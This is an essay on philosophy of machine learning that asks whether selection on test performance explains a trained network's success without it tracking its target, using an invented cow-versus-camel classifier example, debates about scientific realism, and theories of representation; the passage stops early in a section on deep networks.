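# Does selection on test performance explain the success of learned systems without their tracking the target?

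## The question and the terms it needs

A learned system is a computer program whose behaviour comes from examples. Nobody writes the rule by which it sorts photographs or classifies tissue samples. An automatic procedure adjusts the program until its answers fit the examples, and developers keep the version that does best on a test. Most current learned systems are neural networks, which are very large formulas with many adjustable numbers. Many of them do the job their makers had in mind, and there are two competing accounts of why. On one account, the history of adjustment and testing explains the success, whatever goes on inside the network. On the other, lasting success would be inexplicable unless something inside the network varied with the thing its makers want it to detect. A small invented case shows where the two accounts differ and introduces most of the vocabulary.

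### Two classifiers with one score

Suppose an agency wants to label photographs as "cow" or "camel", and half of them show each animal. Photographers found most of the cows in pasture and most of the camels in desert, so 95% of the pictures show either a cow on grass or a camel off it. The other 5% show a cow off grass or a camel on it.

Classifier A's answer depends on the animal's outline, legs and hump. It errs on 5% of the photographs, whatever the background. Classifier B uses only the background, answering "cow" if it is green and "camel" otherwise, so it errs on exactly the photographs that show a cow without a green background or a camel with one. The table gives the expected number of correct answers on 10,000 photographs, first in a test that resembles the original collection and then in a place where the usual pairing of animal and background holds only half the time.

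| Photographs | Number | A correct | B correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test: grass goes with the label | 9,500 | 9,025 | 9,500 |
| Test: grass does not go with the label | 500 | 475 | 0 |
| Test: total | 10,000 | 9,500 (95%) | 9,500 (95%) |
| New place: grass goes with the label | 5,000 | 4,750 | 5,000 |
| New place: grass does not go with the label | 5,000 | 4,750 | 0 |
| New place: total | 10,000 | 9,500 (95%) | 5,000 (50%) |

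On the test, A classifies 475 fewer photographs correctly than B in the large group and 475 more in the small one, so their totals are equal. In an actual test of this size, chance would separate their scores by about thirty photographs in either direction, and a developer who kept the better scorer would in effect be choosing at random. A test ten times as large would not help, because the expected scores would still be equal. In the new place, A still scores 95%, while B does no better than guessing.

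The animals come from a thought experiment in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), in which a network learns to call green landscapes cows and beige ones camels, and then fails on easy pictures of cows on a beach. It built on a real observation in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), where a commercial image recogniser labelled a cow on an Alpine pasture correctly but missed cows on a beach.

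### How training can end in either classifier

Both classifiers could come out of the same procedure. The agency first collects photographs with the correct labels attached, and most of these become the training data, the examples to which the procedure fits the network. The network's adjustable numbers, its parameters, start at random values. For each photograph the network computes a number between 0 and 1, which developers treat as the probability of "cow". A loss function turns the distance between that number and the correct label into a penalty. Calculus then gives, for every parameter, the direction in which a small change would lower the average penalty on the training data. Gradient descent makes those small changes and repeats the process many times over. In symbols, each step is

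$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the parameters, $L$ for the average penalty and $\eta$ for a small step size. Only the labels connect this formula to animals. Any feature of the picture that lowers the penalty will do.

Relying on grass lowers the loss a great deal. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) notes about this case that background colour is a very easy signal to use and that relying on it barely hurts the loss. A network that relies on grass is already right on 95% of its training photographs, so only the remaining 5% still produce a large penalty. Further training steps may bring in features of the animal. They may also just fit those remaining photographs one by one, so that the network gets them right without getting better at new ones, a fault called overfitting.

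The usual guard against overfitting is a held-out test: the agency sets some labelled photographs aside before training and scores the network on them afterwards. If several networks are available, perhaps from different random starts or different designs, the agency keeps the one with the best score. This is selection on test performance, or model selection. (Careful developers hold back two batches, one for choosing the winner and one for a final score, because the winner of a contest has usually had some luck in it. Both batches come from the same collection, so the precaution does nothing to separate A from B.)

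The word "selection" also has a wider use. Pizzochero and Ratti (2026), in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, describe training itself as selection, since gradient descent picks one setting of the parameters from all those the network's design allows. That description is fair, but gradient descent changes a single network step by step in response to training errors, whereas selection on test performance discards some networks and leaves the rest unchanged.

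If the score does not distinguish A from B, something else must determine which of them training produces. Part of the answer is inductive bias, a learning method's preference for some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with an even simpler task, telling drawings of stars from drawings of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners and smaller. At least three rules therefore solved the task: go by shape, count the white pixels, or go by location. A plain network, in which every unit of one layer connects to every unit of the next, learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the drawings moved. According to Geirhos and colleagues, the design of a convolutional network,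 which applies the same small detectors all over the picture, would have prevented it from learning location. Two methods can therefore learn different rules from the same data and with the same scores.

### Target, proxy and tracking

A system's target is the feature of the world it is meant to detect, predict or pursue. In the example, the target is the kind of animal. A proxy is a different feature that is correlated with the target in the training and test data, as grass is here. Which feature counts as the target depends on what people want from the system. If the agency had wanted to map pasture, grass would have been the target and the cow a fairly good proxy. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge this when they write that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". A network cannot learn which feature is intended from pictures in which both fit the labels equally well.

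Machine-learning papers often use other names for this distinction. Geirhos and colleagues call a rule like B's a shortcut, because it does well on the ordinary test and fails on data that differ systematically from it. Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious if we do not expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past. Because this second definition concerns the future, applying it requires a judgement about the world that no statistic of the existing photographs can supply.

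Photographs are in-distribution when they come from the same source, in the same way, as the training data. The agency's held-out test is in-distribution because the agency split one collection at random into training and test photographs. A distribution shift is a change in how the inputs arise, after which regularities in the training data may no longer hold. The move to the new place is such a shift because the cows and camels look the same but stand on different ground.

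Random division can hide what a classifier depends on. Suppose the photographs came from two countries in equal numbers, and grass went with the label 92% of the time in one and 98% in the other. Scored by country, B would get 92% and 98% while A would get 95% both times, which would strongly suggest that B depends on grass. If the photographs are mixed, each classifier has a single score of 95%. Arjovsky and colleagues object to shuffling for this reason. Their example is MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, whose makers took digits from different writers under different conditions and carefully mixed them between training and test. Shuffling makes the training and test sets more alike, but it discards the information about which regularities are stable from one writer to the next.

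A system tracks its target when it has an internal state that varies with the target even where proxies for the target do not, and when its outputs depend on that state. Agreement within the test is too weak a standard, because B's internal state for "green" goes with cows in 95% of the test photographs. The state must also vary with the animal in cases like the cow at the beach and the camel in the meadow. The outputs must depend on the state because a network might contain a state that varied faithfully with the animal but had no influence on the answer. Such a network would have information about cows but would still sort by grass. Theories of representation differ on whether a tracking state is also *about* cows, as a representation would be.

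Tracking also comes in degrees. Suppose that one photograph in ten is too blurred for the animal to be recognisable, and that all of A's errors come from these pictures, where it guesses and is right half the time. A third classifier, C, identifies the animal in the clear pictures, just as A does, but uses the grass in the blurred ones. On the test C scores 90% plus 95% of the remaining 10%, or 99.5%, so selection would pick it over A and B. In the new place C's score drops to 95%, level with A, and if every cow stood on sand and every camel on grass, C would score 90%, which is below A. C tracks the animal over nine tenths of its range, but its whole lead on the test comes from the proxy. Trained networks are probably more like C than like A or B, so an answer to whether a network tracks the target will often need to state on which inputs and to what extent.

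### Two explanations of success

The rival accounts predate neural networks and come from a dispute about scientific theories. According to the no-miracles argument, predictive success would be a miracle unless the theory or model behind it were approximately true or accurate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism* traces the name to Hilary Putnam's 1975 remark that realism "is the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle". Applied to the agency's network, the argument is that no system could be right about thousands of unfamiliar photographs by accident, so something in it must correspond to the difference between cows and camels. In *Explaining AI's Successes*, Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel (2026) defend a cautious version for AI, in which success is evidence of quasi-representations, states that would count as representations if they were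 also about something.

The selectionist explanation says that our theories or models succeed because people discarded the unsuccessful ones. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen gave its best-known form in 1980, using an analogy to the survival of well-adapted organisms. On this account, the agency's network scores 95% because the agency discarded every candidate that scored less, and we don't need to suppose any hidden accuracy to explain its score. Pizzochero and Ratti argue similarly that a network's success on inputs like its training data is no miracle, since the selection of the model explains it.

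Classifier B is a problem for both accounts. Its success is no accident, but it has no state that tracks cows, so non-accidental success doesn't imply tracking the target. Selection discarded the other candidates, but that doesn't explain why B is right about a particular photograph. The explanation involves grass, a real feature of the picture that B detects correctly. The 95% score depends on some reliable link between the network and the world, but it doesn't show whether the network tracks the target.

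That gap matters in practice because the two links support different expectations once the system leaves its test. B's score is always $g$, the share of photographs in which the background matches the label (grass for cows, no grass for camels), while A's stays at 95% as long as the animals remain as recognisable as before. Someone who knows only the test score can't rule out any result from 95% down to zero, which is what B would score if all the cows were on beaches and all the camels in meadows. If the photographs keep coming from the same source, the difference may never show, and an agency that is sure of its source could reasonably ignore it, but few users are that sure. A hospital that takes over another hospital's network for detecting metastases (secondary tumours) has to know whether the network relies on the tissue or on the way the first hospital stained its slides.

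Nor does A's steady 95% make it safe against every change. At night, or with a breed of cow that the training data lacked, a classifier that does read the animal could fail too, so a fall in the score is not enough to convict a system of relying on a proxy. To judge a given system one needs several kinds of evidence, and it helps to take them in this order:

1. Fix the success to be explained: one correct answer, a test score, or success that continues in new conditions.
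2. Fix what would count as tracking this target, before looking at results.
3. Compute selection's share, that is, how much of the success the discarding of weaker candidates would produce by itself.
4. List the proxies that would score as well on the same test.
5. Test the system under shifts that pull those proxies away from the target.
6. Look inside the network for a state that varies with the target, and check that the outputs depend on it.
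7. Weigh the results together, including how broad the success is and how many proxies could still account for it.

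## Deciding which success has to be explained

The question "why does the agency's network succeed?" has three readings. The first is why the agency has a successful network at all, given that most parameter settings would sort photographs no better than chance. The second is why this particular network gets its answers right, whether on one photograph or over a whole test. The third is why it will keep getting them right, which is what a buyer wants to know. "The agency threw the bad networks away" answers the first question quite well but hardly answers the other two.

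Much of the dispute between selectionists and defenders of the no-miracles argument arises because the two sides are often answering different questions about success. Most of them were writing about scientific theories, so their arguments need some adjustment before they apply to a trained network.

### The mouse and the cat

Bas van Fraassen set out the selectionist explanation in two paragraphs of *The Scientific Image* (1980). He defends constructive empiricism there, the view that accepting a theory means believing only that it is right about what people can observe, so a person can accept a theory without believing in its electrons or fields. He agreed that the regular success of scientific predictions needs explaining, but he wanted an explanation that didn't assume theories are true about unobservable things.

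Van Fraassen used the example of a mouse that runs from a cat. St Augustine had said that the mouse runs because it perceives that the cat is its enemy. Van Fraassen's Darwinist tells us not to ask why the mouse runs. Species that could not cope with their enemies no longer exist, so only those that can are left. He argued that scientific theories also face fierce competition, and that the survivors are those that "latched on to actual regularities in nature".

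Taken at face value, the story about species explains why the world has no mice that sit still in front of cats. It doesn't explain what happens in a mouse when a cat walks in. A zoologist would explain that by the mouse's eyes, ears and nervous system. Park (2014), in *On the Evolutionary Defense of Scientific Antirealism*, draws the same distinction for science. To explain why we have successful theories, we give the history that produced them, but to explain why the kinetic theory of heat is successful, we need a property of that theory. K. Brad Wray, the philosopher who has done most to develop van Fraassen's two paragraphs, reads them as explaining why we have successful theories. Van der Merwe (2023), in *Grounding the Selectionist Explanation for the Success of Science*, reports Wray's view that the explanation isn't about any specific theory or a feature that successful theories share.

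But van Fraassen's remark about regularities does bear on the individual theory. Syrjänen (2022), in *The Epistemic Role of Prediction in Science*, reads it as the anti-realist's own account of why a theory works, which is that the theory is right about observable regularities, whether or not it is right about the hidden entities it describes. On that reading, the complaint that van Fraassen attributed success to luck is unfair, because he never did.

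The remark fits Classifier B, which latched on to an actual regularity: photographers found most of their cows on grass. But the parallel with theories is limited, because realists and anti-realists disagree about things that nobody can observe, whereas anyone can see a cow, and a pathologist can check a tissue sample for metastases. A person could accept van Fraassen's view about electrons and still find out, by ordinary experiments, whether a network depends on the cow or on the grass.

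### Finalists, club members and readers

Suppose someone does offer selection as the reason a particular theory succeeds. Park objects that this reverses cause and effect. Scientists kept the kinetic theory of heat because it made true predictions, so its success caused its survival and cannot be explained by it. Syrjänen traces the usual form of the complaint to Alan Musgrave, who said in 1988 that van Fraassen had changed the subject.

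In 1997, Jarrett Leplin used the example of Wimbledon finalists. The hard contest for places in the tournament and the rounds the finalists had to win explain why only great players reach the final, but not why these two players are great. Their greatness explains how they got through the rounds. Peter Lipton had made the same point in 1991 with a club that admits only people with red hair. The admission rule explains why everyone in the club has red hair, but not why a given member has it, which is probably explained by genes.

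Elliott Sober had already worked out the general distinction for evolutionary biology in *The Nature of Selection* (1984). He imagined a classroom that admits only children who can read at third-grade level. The admission test explains why everyone in the room reads at that level. It doesn't explain why Sam, one of those children, can read, because taking the test didn't teach him. If Sam had been unable to read, he would have been kept out, and the room would still have contained only readers. The explanation of Sam's reading has to come from his own history, such as his lessons and practice. Sober concluded that natural selection explains the make-up of a population, while inheritance and development explain the traits of its individual members, such as his own opposable thumb.

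Sober's reasoning applies to selection on test performance. If the agency trains twenty networks and keeps the best, that network gives the same answers to the same photographs as it would have if the agency had never trained the others. So choosing among finished networks explains why the agency has a good one but, by Sober's reasoning, not how that network arrives at an answer.

The objection is sound, but it helps the no-miracles argument less than its proponents suppose. It shows that a successful individual must have some property that explains its success, but not that this is the property the selectors wanted. A player might reach the Wimbledon final with a serve that suits grass and be ordinary on clay. A club member might have dyed his hair to get in. A child might get into Sober's classroom by memorizing the test passage. Each has a feature that explains how they got in, but a different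 test would expose them. The same is true of B, which passes because it is sensitive to green.

### Whether gradient descent is cumulative selection

Karen Neander challenged Sober's conclusion in a series of papers beginning in 1988. She argued that he had in mind single-round selection, which sorts things that already exist, as a sieve does. Natural selection is usually cumulative, with each round working on the results of earlier ones. An eye evolves through many changes. If an early change is useful, its bearers leave more offspring, and after some generations millions of animals carry it. The next useful change then has millions of chances to occur in an animal that already has the first. Selection has therefore made the eye more likely to arise at all, and on Neander's view it helps explain why an individual animal has eyes.

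Accumulation can greatly reduce the number of attempts a search needs. A lock with ten dials of ten digits has ten billion combinations. A thief who learns only whether the lock opens will need about five billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, the thief needs at most ten attempts per dial, or a hundred in all, because each correct digit can stay in place while the thief looks for the next.

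A defender of Sober can reply that selection among an animal's ancestors determines which animals are born, while a given animal has eyes because its parents passed them on. Whether this reply works depends partly on whether the same animal could have had different ancestors, which is a difficult question.

Gradient descent looks at first like a clear case of accumulation. Each step starts from the parameters that the previous step produced and keeps most of the improvement made so far. Nobody would find a working network by testing random values for millions of parameters, just as the thief would not open the lock by guessing. The difficulty about ancestors also disappears, since a single network persists throughout training and the history is clearly its own.

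The comparison is weaker in other respects. Biological selection requires a population whose members vary and leave different numbers of offspring. Gradient descent can work on a single network, and it calculates the direction of each change instead of relying on chance variation. Calling each setting of the parameters the parent of the next adds little. Training is more like Sam's reading lessons, because it changes the individual that later takes the test. Sober said this kind of history was missing from the admission rule. So Sober and Neander could both accept that a network's training helps explain why that network succeeds, and they would disagree only about whether to call the explanation selectionist.

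The training history explains why the penalty on the training photographs is low. In B's case, a small increase in the influence of green might have reduced the average penalty, so the procedure made that change, and a few thousand more steps in much the same direction produced a network that scores 95%. That would fully explain B's score. The explanation for A would mention outlines and humps instead of green, but anyone who recorded only the falling penalty would have two similar curves and no way to tell which network was which. A training history can show what a network depends on only if it includes what changed inside the network, and examining those changes means studying the network's structure as well as its past.

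### A network without a history

Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel constructed a version of the no-miracles argument for AI systems that ignores how the systems came about. They claim only that it is as good as the usual argument about theories, not that either is sound. Their example is AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. At CASP14, a competition that compares such predictions with shapes measured in the laboratory, its median error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångström, a little under a ten-billionth of a metre. The runner-up's was 2.8 ångström. The three philosophers argue that we need to explain why the system succeeds in its present state. They say its training on a large database of known structures doesn't explain this, because AlphaFold 2 would perform just as well if it had popped into existence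 on DeepMind's servers without any training. If the no-miracles argument is sound, the explanation is that the system accurately represents its target.

They use Leplin's tennis players in a similar way. Some people who could reach the Wimbledon final never enter, perhaps for political reasons. Technique, fitness and judgement explain their ability too, even though no tournament selected them.

The first step of the argument is hard to dispute. A network's output depends on its input, its present parameters and sometimes random numbers drawn while it runs, so a duplicate with the same parameters would behave the same way, wherever it came from. Selection and training are therefore not needed to explain why the network, as it now is, gives a particular answer.

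Concluding from this that a network represents the target accurately requires a further premise. If a copy of Classifier B popped into existence with every parameter in place, it too would score 95% on the agency's test, with no training and no rivals, and its present structure would completely explain the score. But that structure detects green, which is only a proxy for the target. Since the thought experiment works equally well for a network that detects a proxy, it can't be evidence that a network detects the target.

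The alternatives are subtler for AlphaFold 2 than in the example of grass and cows. The system takes in the sequences of a protein's evolutionary relatives, because relatives tend to fold alike, and it can use known structures as templates. Its accuracy might depend on something close to the physical constraints on folding, on regularities within protein families that biologists have already studied, or on both. An untrained duplicate would depend on the same things and would do well or badly on the same unfamiliar proteins.

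The thought experiment also obscures the role of history in explaining why the real system's millions of parameters suit the world's proteins. Training adjusted them to data about proteins, whereas the duplicate's parameters would suit proteins only by an astonishing coincidence. Present structure explains each answer, while the history explains why a structure that gives such answers exists. Someone who wants to understand a success may reasonably ask for both explanations.

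### Whether the two explanations compete

Kok Yong Lee argued in 2021 that the realist and selectionist explanations of a theory's success complement each other because they answer different questions. Lee borrowed a scheme from the biologist Niko Tinbergen, who distinguished four questions about any animal behaviour: what mechanism produces it, how it develops in the individual, what it contributes to survival, and how it evolved. "Why do elephants have long noses?" may be a request for the genes that make noses grow or for the ancestral history in which long-nosed elephants did better. Both answers can be right, and full understanding needs both. Lee classed the realist explanation as mechanical and the selectionist one as historical.

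In *The Realist and Selectionist Explanations for the Success of Science* (2022), Park agrees that the two explanations are compatible, and that selectionists have therefore not produced a rival to the realist one. But he thinks it goes too far to call them complementary, because two explanations can complement each other only if both are true. We don't say that Zeus's anger and the collision of warm and cold air are complementary explanations of the mythological and atmospheric sides of lightning, because we think the first is false. The selectionist disputes that the realist explanation is true, so Lee begs the question by calling the two complementary.

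This is a fair criticism, and it matters for networks. A network that went through selection may also track the target, but it doesn't follow that an account of the network must mention tracking to be complete. The account does need the mechanism that Lee asks for, since something in the network produces its answers, but that mechanism could be a detector of green rather than a detector of cows. Lee's scheme is also useful because it includes Tinbergen's question about development, which covers training separately from both the mechanism and the selection of finished candidates.

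Park also accuses Wray of defeating himself. Wray uses evolutionary theory to explain the success of science, but he also argues that present successful theories are probably false because past ones turned out to be. Evolutionary theory is a successful present theory, so by Wray's own argument it is probably false, and he can't use it. Whether or not this objection works against Wray, it doesn't apply to a selectionist explanation of a neural network's success. A developer who says they tested twenty candidates and deleted nineteen is reporting what happened and needs no theory from biology.

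### Success that continues

It is harder for the selectionist to explain why theories that predicted well in the past should go on doing so. Lipton and the philosopher Stathis Psillos objected that selection can't explain this. A theory survives selection by fitting results already in hand, and any number of theories could fit those results but make different predictions about the next one.

Wray answers by appealing to the comparison with species. He says we aren't surprised when a species that has survived until now continues to survive. We would be surprised if it didn't, unless we knew that the environment had changed or that new competitors had arrived. This is reasonable over short periods but less so over long ones, since nearly all the species that have ever lived are extinct and environmental change is a normal part of the history of life. For a network, the whole difficulty lies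 in Wray's exception for a changed environment. B will continue to succeed as long as grass keeps appearing with cows, but past selection gives no assurance about a place where they don't appear together.

Even in an unchanged environment, selection can preserve successes that don't last. Syrjänen describes how this happens in parts of psychology, where researchers test many hypotheses and journals prefer surprising positive results. He cites Wilson and Wixted's estimates that only about 20% of the effects researchers look for in cognitive psychology are real, and 9% in social psychology. Suppose social psychologists test 1,000 hypotheses, 90 of them true, with experiments that detect 80% of real effects and wrongly confirm 5% of unreal ones. About 72 true hypotheses and 46 false ones succeed. If journals publish only the successes, nearly two in five published results are flukes, and selection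 fully explains why those flukes were published. Repeating the experiments would usually expose them. A large enough held-out test protects a network against such flukes, and statistics can then guarantee, within limits, that its score will hold on further photographs from the same source, but not on photographs from a different one.

Wray also claims that selectionists can explain why once-successful theories failed, and realists can't. Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy served for centuries until Galileo saw things through his telescope that it couldn't explain. A realist who had explained its success by its truth could hardly explain its failure by saying that it had stopped being true. Park replies that realists speak of approximate truth, which leaves room for failures, and that Ptolemy's theory lost to one that was closer to the truth. Greater success can indicate that a theory is closer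 to the truth even if no theory is completely true, just as people in Los Angeles who each take a step towards the White House get closer to it without reaching it.

That reply may hold for the replacement of Ptolemy by Copernicus. It doesn't hold for networks in general, because a network can score higher without tracking the target any better. Classifier C beat A on the agency's test only by using the grass in blurred pictures. B would beat a network that used only the animal and got 90% right. Both sides can explain why networks that rely on a proxy fail. They fail when the regularity they relied on stops holding, which can happen without any change in the network.

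Wray treats success as relative. A theory only has to do better than its existing competitors, and scientists set the standard according to their interests and goals. Van der Merwe objects that, if psychological and social factors had the last word, science would resemble art, where the standards for selecting works change with fashion. Scientific standards have stayed fairly stable, which van der Merwe attributes to a "testability norm", the requirement that theories make claims about the physical world that observation could refute. He compares this to a murder trial, where eyewitness reports may inform the court but DNA and fingerprints compel its verdict. On this view, the external world explains why scientists select the theories they do and, through that selection, why those theories succeed. An anti-realist can accept this account, and van der Merwe offers it as a correction within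 selectionism that leaves the dispute with realism open.

Both men are partly right about machine learning. Developers choose the test, the scoring rule and the level they will accept, and the best candidate wins even if all of them are poor, so a network can survive selection with a score of 60%. But once developers have fixed the test, the labels and photographs determine which network scores highest, whatever the developers prefer. B's success depends on the external world through people's habit of keeping cows in pasture. Van der Merwe's correction shows that a successful network is connected to the world, but a connection to a proxy such as pasture is enough.

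### Success by resemblance to the truth

In 2000, P. Kyle Stanford proposed a different anti-realist explanation, one that does address the individual theory. He suggested that a false theory succeeds because its predictions are close to those of the true account of the same domain. On this view, Ptolemy's astronomy succeeded because the positions it predicted for the planets were close to the correct ones. This explanation doesn't require anything in Ptolemy's picture of the heavens to be even approximately true.

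Saying that Ptolemy's predictions resembled those of the true account explains very little on its own. The true account makes correct predictions, so this comes close to saying that Ptolemy's were nearly correct, which is what we wanted to explain. Astronomers can add a reason for the resemblance. Ptolemy had each planet travel on a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre travelled on a larger one. For the outer planets, the epicycle reproduced the effect of the Earth's yearly motion around the Sun, even though in his theory the Earth did not move.

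Knowing why the epicycles succeeded also shows where they would fail. They matched the apparent positions of the planets, which for centuries were nearly all that anyone could check. But those positions didn't settle how Venus should be lit. Galileo saw Venus go through a full set of phases, as it must if it circles the Sun, and Ptolemy's arrangement could not produce them. Astronomers could not have discovered this failure by improving the fit to planetary positions.

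Stanford's proposal applies easily to B. B's answers resemble those of a classifier that reads the animal on 95% of the agency's photographs. This alone only restates the score. The explanation becomes useful when it adds that the resemblance comes from where farmers keep cows and photographers find them, and will therefore fail for cows on a beach. Likewise, a hospital that takes over a network for finding metastases may accept that the network's verdicts have so far resembled a good pathologist's, and still need to know what produced the resemblance.

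## Saying what would count as tracking the target

Two people can agree about everything a network does and still disagree about whether it represents cows. One may require only that something inside the network correlates with cows, while the other may require an internal state that is about cows and can be wrong about them. A hospital that chooses between such standards after seeing the results will be tempted to choose the one its network meets.

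Standards for tracking the target range from weak to strong. The weakest requires only that an internal state correlate with the target. Another requires the system to use information about the target. A stronger standard requires relations among the internal states to correspond to relations in the world, as distances on a map correspond to distances on the ground. The strongest requires the state to have the target as its content, and many philosophers think that a state's function fixes its content.

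### Correlation, and information that the network uses

Tree rings carry information about a tree's age because the two vary together in a lawful way. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) gives this example to distinguish natural information from representation, since the rings carry the information whether or not anything uses it.

Correlation alone doesn't distinguish the agency's two classifiers on its test. Someone who knows only that half the photographs show cows lacks one bit of information about the animal in the next one. If B's errors fall equally on cows and camels, its internal state for green supplies about 0.71 of that bit. A's state for the animal's shape supplies the same amount, because it also matches the label 95% of the time. The two differ only in the new place, where A's state still supplies 0.71 of a bit and B's supplies none. Computation can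 also lose information about the animal but can't add any, so if correlation were the standard, no state the network computes could represent the cow better than the raw photograph does.

One remedy is to count only information in a usable format, such as information that a weighted sum of the network's activity could extract. *Use and usability* (2026) points out that this is not enough either, because information that no other part of the system receives plays no role in producing behaviour or in explaining it.

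*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) combines these ideas into three criteria. Harding meant them for networks that process language, but they suit other networks too. They apply to a pattern of activity inside a network, a property of the inputs (here, the kind of animal) and a task, meaning a set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is.

- Information: the activity bears information about the property.
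- Use: the network uses that information to perform the task.
- Misrepresentation: the activity could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property for some input.

Harding offers these as building blocks for a theory of representation, not a complete definition. Classifier A meets all three for the animal. Its state for outline, legs and hump correlates with the animal, its answers depend on that state, and a blurred image of a camel can put it in the state that normally correlates with cows.

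More surprisingly, B also meets them. Its state for green carries information about the animal. B uses that information, because it would have to guess if an experimenter erased everything in the state that helps predict the animal. When a cow on a beach leads B to answer "camel", we can naturally say that B has misrepresented the animal. So on the agency's test, B's state counts as representing the animal as well as the background.

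This happens because Harding's criteria are relative to a task. If the task is the photographs from the new place, B's state no longer carries any information about the animal, so it fails. The criteria can separate a target from a proxy only if the judge supplies enough inputs in which the two differ. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects to this relativity for a different reason. Relativity to a task, it argues, makes claims about representation less general and so less useful in explanations. That is a serious problem for a buyer who is about to change the task.

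Philosophers also disagree about whether to require the possibility of misrepresentation. Harding includes this requirement because a representation should help explain failures as well as successes. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives the example of a network that must determine whether two faces show the same expression before it can reach its final answer. If its internal state for "same" is on when the expressions differ, that mistake helps explain the wrong answer. *Representation in large language models* omits the requirement, on the view that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves, and *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) treats it as redundant for beliefs. Anyone judging whether a network tracks the target has a practical reason to keep the requirement, because we can't say that the network is usually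 accurate about the target unless we can say which of its states would be mistakes about it.

### Structural correspondence

Some philosophers don't think a detector represents anything, however well it works. William Ramsey regards a detector's states as triggers or relays, like a doorbell, and reserves the word "representation" for things that stand in for what they represent, as a map does. On a structural account, the pattern of relations among internal states has to match the pattern among things in the world.

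This standard suits some networks much better than others. AlphaFold 2 estimates distances between many pairs of amino acids, so one can check whether the whole arrangement matches the protein. A classifier with two answers needs only one internal distinction, which leaves almost no structure to compare. It would be odd to reject A for that reason if the agency only wants to sort cows from camels. *The many problems with S-representation (and how to solve them)* avoids this result by treating structural correspondence as sufficient for representation but not necessary.

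Structure by itself does not exclude proxies either. A network that grades tumours from one to four might have internal states that fall in the same order as the grades. But if the hospital stained the more serious cases more darkly, that order might match the darkness of the stain just as well.

### Content fixed by function

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) credits the philosopher Jerry Fodor with the argument that causes alone don't fix content. If a state were about whatever causes it, as the simplest account of content holds, then A's cow state would be partly about a blurred camel that triggered it, and A could never be wrong.

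Teleosemanticists try to account for error by appealing to function. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping is what helped animals with hearts survive. A heart that stops pumping still has that function but fails to perform it. Similarly, teleosemanticists argue that a state represents what it was selected to respond to, or to help the animal deal with, and that it misrepresents when it occurs without that thing.

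The theory's defenders differ about which function determines a state's content. For Ruth Millikan, who developed the theory in 1984, the content is what has to be true in the world for the parts of the system that use the state to do their job. For Karen Neander, it is the feature of the world that the parts producing the state have the function of responding to. Nicholas Shea's 2018 version, varitel semantics, starts from a behaviour that selection or learning has stabilised. The content is the information the state carries that helps explain how the system performs that behaviour.

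On all these views, selection on test performance and gradient descent are compatible with the claim that a network represents cows, and may be part of what makes it true, because they give the network's states their functions. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes the training of language models as artificial selection, and Harding adds that selection also acts on populations of models, since people stop using the less successful ones. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue similarly in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that when developers train chatbots further to meet norms such as factual accuracy, the training can favour internal states that carry information about the world and not only about words.

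Teleosemantics also applies to the thought experiment in which AlphaFold 2 pops into existence untrained. The case resembles that of Swampman, a being with no past who is physically identical to a person. On the classical form of the theory, Swampman's states are about nothing because they have no history to give them functions. *The Concept of Representation in ML* reports Shea's reply that the states have no settled content at first but can acquire it as Swampman acts, gets feedback and learns. The same would presumably be true of the untrained AlphaFold 2. Its predictions would be no worse than the trained system's, however, so a hospital deciding how far to rely on a network has no reason to care about this difference.

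### A frog, a fly and a pellet

A frog snaps at flies, and also at small dark pellets that an experimenter moves past its eyes. Something in its nervous system goes into the same state each time, and that state triggers the tongue. If the state means "fly", the frog is mistaken about the pellet, but if it means "small dark moving thing", the frog is right, even though the pellet isn't food.

Selection history doesn't seem to settle whether a frog's signal means "fly" or "small dark moving thing". Suppose that in the ponds where frogs evolved, the small dark moving things were always flies. Frogs that snapped at flies would then have eaten the same meals and left the same number of offspring as frogs that snapped at small dark moving things. Fodor argued in 1990 that selection therefore can't separate properties that always occur together. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) presents this as the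 complaint that teleosemantics leaves content indeterminate.

Neander holds that the frog's visual system has the function of responding to small, dark, moving things, because it finds flies by responding to those features. On this view, snapping at the pellet is not a mistake. For Millikan it is a mistake, because snapping benefited the frog only when the thing was food. Shea requires that the information explain the success directly. The frog's sensitivity to small dark things explains how it got fed only because those things were food, so this requirement also seems to favour food. Each answer is reasonable, but they give the same state different contents, and Fodor could fairly say that the choice between them comes from the theory and not from the frog's history.

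The problem is less severe for the agency's network. In 5% of the training photographs, grass appeared without cows or cows without grass, and each time the penalty depended on the animal. This gives some reason to say that B's state has the function of indicating cows and performs it badly. But in the drawings of stars and moons that Geirhos and colleagues used for training, shape and location were perfectly correlated, so Fodor's problem arises in full. Nothing in the training data could make the network's state about shape rather than location, although moving the drawings showed which of the two it depended on.

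The parties to the frog dispute also agree that the frog responds to a pellet as it does to a fly. They disagree only about whether that is an error. If Millikan is right, the frog's state represents food without distinguishing food from pellets, just as B's state may represent cows without distinguishing a cow on a beach from a camel on a beach. So a state can represent the target without tracking it. A judge who established that a network represents metastases in Millikan's sense would still have to find out whether it relies on the stain.

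### Whether deep networks represent their targets

Philosophers of science have a separate dispute about deep networks (networks with many layers), which grew out of work on scientific models. Ronald Giere held that a model represents only because scientists intend it to. Anything resembles anything else in some respect, so someone has to say which resemblances matter. A sitter also resembles their portrait without representing it, so resemblance isn't enough for representation.

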